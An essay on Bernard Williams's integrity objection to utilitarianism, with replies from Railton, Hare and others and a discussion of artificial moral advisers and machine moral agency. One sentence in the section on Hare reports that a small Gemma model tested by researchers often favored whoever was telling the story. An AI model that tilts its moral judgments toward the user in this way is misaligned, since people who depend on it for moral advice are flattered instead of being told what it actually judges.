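Williams described two cases in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), a debate with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously.

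Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America. In a town square he finds soldiers about to shoot twenty inhabitants, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one of the captives himself, after which the other nineteen can go. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

Impartial calculation implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought this was wrong for George but probably right for Jim. His objection in Jim's case was that calculation makes the answer obvious, because it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he does himself. Someone who only calculates compares one death with twenty, regardless of who does the killing. Williams accepted that if Jim refused, the victims' relatives could truthfully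 tell him he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative.

The objection in George's case is about integrity. His opposition to these weapons is what Williams calls a commitment, a project or attitude around which someone has built all or part of his life. Suppose the job would bring George's family 20 units of benefit, slower research would bring everyone else 30, and the work would cause George 15 units of distress. The total is +35, so by this calculation he should accept. Someone who wanted the opposite answer could get it by raising the figure for distress above 50.

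Williams thought this would miss the point, because George's distress expresses his belief that the work is wrong and isn't just an unpleasant experience like toothache. He also argued that a strict utilitarian should ignore the distress, because if accepting is the best act before anyone counts it, then by utilitarian standards the distress rests on a mistake. A utilitarian who counts such feelings anyway must also count a prejudiced majority's discomfort at the sight of a harmless minority. With enough prejudiced people, the total could favour removing the minority.

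The calculation therefore counts George's conviction as either a drawback or an error. Either way, he has to set it aside as soon as other people's plans change the total, so a stranger's enthusiasm for nerve gas determines where George works. Williams called this an attack on integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates a person's actions from the convictions they should come from.

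A utilitarian can reply that George puts his own integrity ahead of the lives of the people the weapons would kill. This reply is stronger than Williams allowed. He said it was not hard to see that George should refuse, but he left vague how much harm the zealous rival would do. If the rival would almost certainly produce a weapon that killed thousands, many people who admire George's refusal would change their minds. They would then be treating integrity as something that enough lives can outweigh, which is closer to utilitarianism than Williams wanted to get.

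### One thought too many

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. A moral theorist might want the man to think that she is his wife, and that in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams said that the second thought is "one thought too many". The man's wife might have hoped that thinking of her would be enough.

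In this case the theorist and Williams agree about what the man should do, and Williams objects only to how the man decides to do it. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes the general complaint that a single overriding desire for the greater good would alienate people from the things they ordinarily care about directly, such as their families and projects.

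### Replies from Railton and Hare

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) takes the complaint seriously and illustrates it with John, an attentive husband, and his wife Anne. When a friend praises John, he explains that people should help others when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this explanation. The same problem can arise with people who aren't utilitarians. Railton also describes Helen, who responds to a friend's thanks by saying that she only did what she owed that friend.

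Railton answers by separating the standard that makes an act right from the way a person decides. Consequentialists can think that the right act is the one with the best results without thinking that people should always work out the results. A tennis player who thinks constantly about winning may play badly, and may win more often if he learns to love the game for its own sake. He still wants to win, and he would give up his new attitude if it made him lose. Similarly, Railton's sophisticated consequentialist aims to lead the life that does the most good, but usually acts from love, habit or loyalty. Juan, for example, looks after his wife Linda because he loves her. If someone asks why he doesn't help needier people instead, he can say that the world is better when people have marriages like his. He would try to live differently if he stopped believing that.

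This also allows a consequentialist to admire George without agreeing with him. People with firm commitments may do more good over a lifetime than people who reconsider everything, so George may have good reason to be someone who refuses such jobs. Railton accepts that an act can come from the best character a person could have and still be wrong. He adds that people often form their deepest projects when young, in a particular family or class, and that someone who never examines those projects loses some autonomy.

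Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton looks for the problem in the wrong place, because relationships differ partly in the conditions that govern them, not only in what people think about from day to day. Suppose a man sincerely enjoys lunch with a colleague but would drop her as soon as she stopped being useful to his career. Even if he thought only about her company during the meal, he wouldn't be much of a friend. Juan's condition is nobler, but Linda's place in his life also depends on something other than her. Railton had partly anticipated this objection, pointing out that nearly every commitment has conditions. A man can't put both his wife and his child first if their needs conflict, but that doesn't make him indifferent to either.

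*The Alienation Objection* describes another strategy, building concern for individuals into the utilitarian's own motive. On this view, a good utilitarian cares about Anne herself, as he does about every other person, and adds up their welfare only because there are many people to care about. That answers the charge that he loves a total instead of people. But Anne hoped he would care more about her than about the stranger drowning beside her, and this view gives him no reason to.

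Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, defends utilitarianism by dividing moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, such as not to lie or break promises, and feel guilty if they violate these principles. At the critical level, they choose the principles and settle conflicts between them by asking what they could accept for everyone in exactly similar situations, whichever person's position they were in. Hare thinks critical thinking leads to the same judgements as utilitarianism.

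In one of Hare's examples, he smuggles a woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage and lies to the guards. He is sure he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty. Hare thinks he would be a worse man if he didn't, because a feeling that prevents most lies is worth having even though it is sometimes out of place. He compares principles like the one against lying to wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce injuries in 95 per cent of severe crashes and increase them in 5 per cent, it makes sense to wear one every time. Jim's reluctance to shoot has the same explanation. Hare says we all have qualms about killing an innocent man and are right to have them, and that a utilitarian can agree.

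Hare's account explains well why Jim should feel terrible. Williams also thought Jim should probably shoot, so the two disagree less about him than their tone suggests. The account fits George less well, because he doesn't regard his opposition to these weapons as a useful reflex. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams objected that nobody can sincerely hold a conviction while regarding it as a device for producing good results. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, adds that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would have to calculate very frequently. In Hare's own first example, which supports McDonough's point, a father has promised his children a picnic when an old friend arrives from Australia for the afternoon.

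### A machine with no wife and no career

Williams's objections assume someone with personal relationships and commitments. A program has no marriage and no cause it has devoted its life to, so calculation can't alienate it from them. If a robot lifeguard can reach only one of two swimmers, it doesn't let either of them down by having no special thought about her. Most people would want it to treat the swimmers alike.

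But a machine often answers on behalf of someone who does have commitments. If Williams is right about George, a machine that advises him to take the job gives him bad advice, even though the machine has no career of its own, because it doesn't account for the fact that George would be the one doing the work. A programmer could add a penalty for acting against one's convictions, which would change the answer in some cases. But Williams thought a person in George's position should try to understand his reactions rather than discount them or merely add them to the sum. A machine might help with that by asking questions.

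The drowning case is different because correct advice could still do damage. A husband who waited on the riverbank for an app to confirm that he was permitted to save his wife would have one thought too many, even if the app's answer was yes. The fault would lie in his asking, though the app might have reasoned well.

Hare's theory also gives less support to calculating machines than it seems to. He imagined two extreme characters, the archangel and the prole. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can work out the best act at once and needs no rules or feelings of guilt. The prole can't think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Hare said that the more closely a person resembles an archangel, the more she should think like one. People should be modest about the resemblance, partly because they tend to "cook" their calculations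 to suit themselves. A language model has no interests of its own to cook them for, but the small Gemma model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested often favored whoever was telling the story, which amounts to cooking them for the user. By Hare's standard, a model like that should rely on firm principles and not work out each case afresh.

### The artificial moral adviser

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a program that would help people make moral decisions. They modelled it on Firth's ideal observer, except that it would apply the user's own values instead of a standard meant for everyone. The user would enter the principles she wanted to follow. The program would gather the relevant facts, which she might not have time to look up, and suggest the option that best fitted her principles. She could then accept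 or reject the suggestion.

Suppose a woman tells an advice program that she cares a great deal about animal suffering and somewhat less about supporting local farms. When she asks where to eat, the program might advise against a nearby restaurant she likes, because its eggs come from caged hens, and recommend one that buys its vegetables from further away. People often fail to live by their own principles out of ignorance or haste, and the program could help with both.

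George is a harder test, because the adviser would need to know what he meant by saying that he opposes chemical and biological weapons. He should take the job and work slowly if he wants as little of this research done as possible, but refuse it if he wants no part in it. Both are natural readings of what he said, and George may not know which view he holds until he has to think about the offer. A good adviser would ask him, but in answering, George would settle most of the moral question himself, and only the factual questions would be left for the adviser.

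Since the user supplies the values, the adviser would improve her consistency and information more than her impartiality. The judge who gave left-handed people no weight could enter that as one of her principles, and the program would help her apply it without exceptions. The adviser also avoids Williams's charge against utilitarianism, because it starts from the user's own commitments and doesn't require her to set them aside.

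### Knowing that something is wrong and understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills raised a different worry in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), which is about taking another person's word on moral questions. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has come to see that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is reliable, so Eleanor believes her. Hills accepts that if the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong.

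Hills treats understanding why an act is wrong as a set of abilities. Someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons. She can also do this in new, similar cases. Eleanor can't, so if someone offers her a leather coat or an oyster, she has to ask her friend again.

People rely on experts about medicine and tax without feeling they have failed, so Hills has to explain why morality is different. She answers that we want to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and to be able to justify ourselves to the people we affect. If Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend said so, she isn't responding to what happens to animals. Hills still allows Eleanor to take her friend's view as advice, by treating it as a reason to look at the question again and judge the arguments for herself.

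An artificial adviser that simply named the right restaurant would leave its user in Eleanor's position, but one that described how the hens live and then asked whether she would feel the same about fish might teach her something. Formosa and Ryan favour using machines as advisers in moral deliberation where time allows, without giving them the final decision.

Hills's argument seems right about Eleanor, but it matters less in urgent cases. If a doctor has five minutes to decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and a program is more reliable than she is, the right decision matters much more to the patients than improving her understanding. Hills also isn't criticizing the adviser's reasoning. Her worry is most serious when the machine reasons well, because nobody could gain moral knowledge by trusting a source that reasoned badly.

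Researchers could also test a machine against her list of abilities, which doesn't mention feelings. Language models can already explain in fresh words why breaking a promise is wrong. They are worse at applying those reasons to a new case, as Kilov and colleagues found when they hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

### What no list of rules contains

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can write down what a good person knows as a set of rules. However carefully someone drew up the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. A kind person often tells a grieving friend the truth, but sometimes keeps quiet or makes a joke, because she sees what the situation calls for. Anyone who tried to turn her choices into rules would have to keep adding exceptions, including exceptions to earlier exceptions.

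McDowell supported this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher shows a pupil how to add 2, and the pupil gets every answer right up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both the rule the teacher meant and some other rule. McDowell argued that even in arithmetic, people agree about how to go on because they share a training, a sense of what is similar, and much of their way of living, not because a formula forces them to agree.

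This is a serious difficulty for machines that follow rules their programmers wrote, such as Arkin's governor. It is less clear what it means for systems that learn. Formosa and Ryan point out that people have trouble writing down how an expert plays the board game Go, but programs learned to play it anyway. A neural network trained on many moral judgements might similarly learn what no set of written rules contains. McDowell thinks people become good in a similar way, through upbringing rather than by memorising a code.

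A trained network is a set of rules in the sense that it consists of fixed numbers and instructions for combining them, and a programmer could print out everything it has learned. But nobody could read the printout as moral principles or use it to decide a case by hand, and McDowell was denying that there are principles of that kind. So a successful network wouldn't refute him, and would be evidence that a machine can do without such principles too.

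The example of the pupil raises a more serious problem for learning systems than the claim about rules does. Any set of training examples fits many patterns, so a system that has matched every example may still continue in a way that people find absurd. Human pupils rarely do this because they are so similar to their teachers. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, but it lacks the bodies and childhoods of the people who wrote it. Testing it on unfamiliar cases can show how often it goes wrong as a result.

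Learning from examples can also produce an ordinary rule. Formosa and Ryan report that the Andersons' program MedEthEx, which learned from ethicists' judgements about patients who refuse treatment, produced a principle no one had stated before. Roughly, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully the patient's own choice and would either cause harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. McDowell would expect exceptions to this rule, and there probably are some, but it is still better guidance than many people have when a frightened patient refuses an operation.

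### Right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser took up McDowell's argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about robot weapons. They then supposed that a robot could make every decision as a good soldier would, and thought that something would still be wrong. They compared the robot with a sociopath who joins the army and kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill, but never sees the harm to them as a reason not to. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser thought that a robot can't act for moral reasons either, because it has no beliefs or desires and can't take something as a reason.

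They treat this as one reason against such weapons, which other reasons could outweigh. That seems wise, because a village might rather be occupied by a scrupulous sociopath than by a well-meaning soldier who panics. Comparing the robot to the sociopath also assumes that the sociopath gets the answers right, so the comparison can't show that the robot would get them wrong.

Formosa and Ryan have a less demanding view of what it takes to act on moral considerations. Like Moor, they think a machine can do this if it represents ethical considerations explicitly and uses them to decide. A care robot that weighs a patient's health against her right to refuse a pill would qualify, even if it weren't conscious. Purves and his colleagues could answer that a variable labelled "harm" is no more a reason to the robot than one labelled "battery level". Both sides are partly right, since the variable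 does explain why the robot acts as it does, but nothing matters to the robot.

### Feeling and caring

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that things can matter only to a sentient being, one that can feel. In *Moral Zombies* (2021) she compares algorithms with the zombies of philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. She argues that such a creature couldn't be a moral agent, because no one can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it. In her view, an algorithm can at most list values and assign numbers to them.

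The argument can't require someone to have felt the very thing she judges. A male obstetrician can understand a good deal about labour pains by extending what he knows from other pains. On Véliz's view, an algorithm has no experience to extend. Whether this would make its verdicts worse is a separate question. A program could learn from patients' reports which of two procedures hurts more, and by how much, and be more accurate than a surgeon who has felt pain but has stopped listening to patients. Psychopaths can often tell right from wrong without caring much, which suggests that moral judgment and caring are partly separable. But the reports come from beings who feel, and if no one had ever described some kind of suffering, a program without feelings would have no obvious way to suspect that it existed.

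Robert Sparrow's *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that moral dilemmas are problems for particular people, and that what someone says about them carries more or less authority depending on how that person has lived. If a woman whose son was murdered says that it's possible to forgive, a listener has reason to take her seriously, whereas a chatbot that says the same thing has no such history. Sparrow concludes that machines could offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

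This explains why advice from a machine can seem hollow even when it's sensible. It also casts doubt on the idea that consistency is always a virtue in a moral adviser. If Jim's problem is partly about what Jim can live with, another person in his position might rightly act differently, and a machine that gave them both the same verdict would be too consistent. But many moral claims don't depend on who makes them. An argument that a hospital is overcharging poor patients is equally good whether a chatbot or a saint makes it.

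Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had come to similar conclusions much earlier. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. It alarmed him that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. He feared losing a human judge who understands from experience what it is to be judged. His argument is about what people owe one another, so it would stand even if a computer sentenced people more fairly.

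In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible to the actual situation. He drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, who had said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. Smith considers this a flaw in the reasoning itself, because a system that doesn't care can't hold itself to the difference between the world and its own representation of it. He doesn't mainly mean that computers lack warmth, and he describes good judgment as dispassionate.

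Suppose a patient's record says that he has refused a transfusion. A program that only reckons accepts the record and advises the staff to respect the refusal. A nurse who cares about the patient notices that the signature doesn't look like his and goes to ask him. If Smith is right, a machine that doesn't care will make mistakes of this kind, however well it calculates. But engineers could train a program to check doubtful records, and it might then catch more forged signatures than a tired nurse does. Smith could reply that it will still miss problems the engineers didn't anticipate. His objection is partly a prediction about performance, so it is easier to test than Véliz's or Weizenbaum's.

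### Moral agents and good reasoners

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that a moral agent does not need feelings. They counted something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They called the result a "mind-less morality". In their view, an artificial agent can be accountable, meaning that it is the source of a harm and people may correct, disconnect or delete it, without being responsible in the sense of deserving blame.

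The proposal makes it easier to talk about harms that no person intended, but it sets a low standard for moral agency. A spam filter that learned to discard a hospital's letters would count as a moral agent. Calling it one means that it did harm and that someone should fix it, but doesn't imply that it can reason about letters or patients. Formosa and Ryan assign blame to people. They compare a machine's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every move, and they would use regulation to settle who pays.

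If Floridi and Sanders are right, a machine can be a moral agent without reasoning well about morality. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee receives an unsigned memo about whether to keep treating an unconscious man. The memo sets out his earlier wishes, the likely course of his illness and a consideration everyone had overlooked, and the committee follows its advice. A week later the members learn that a language model wrote it. They can't ask the author to meet the family, share the blame if they were wrong, or worry about the decision. Véliz, Weizenbaum, and Purves and his colleagues would all say, for different reasons, that no moral agent wrote the memo, but its argument is still as good as it was when the committee accepted it.

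McDowell and Smith would instead warn the committee that an author of this kind may have left something out. To check, the members would have to take the memo back to the patient's room and his family.
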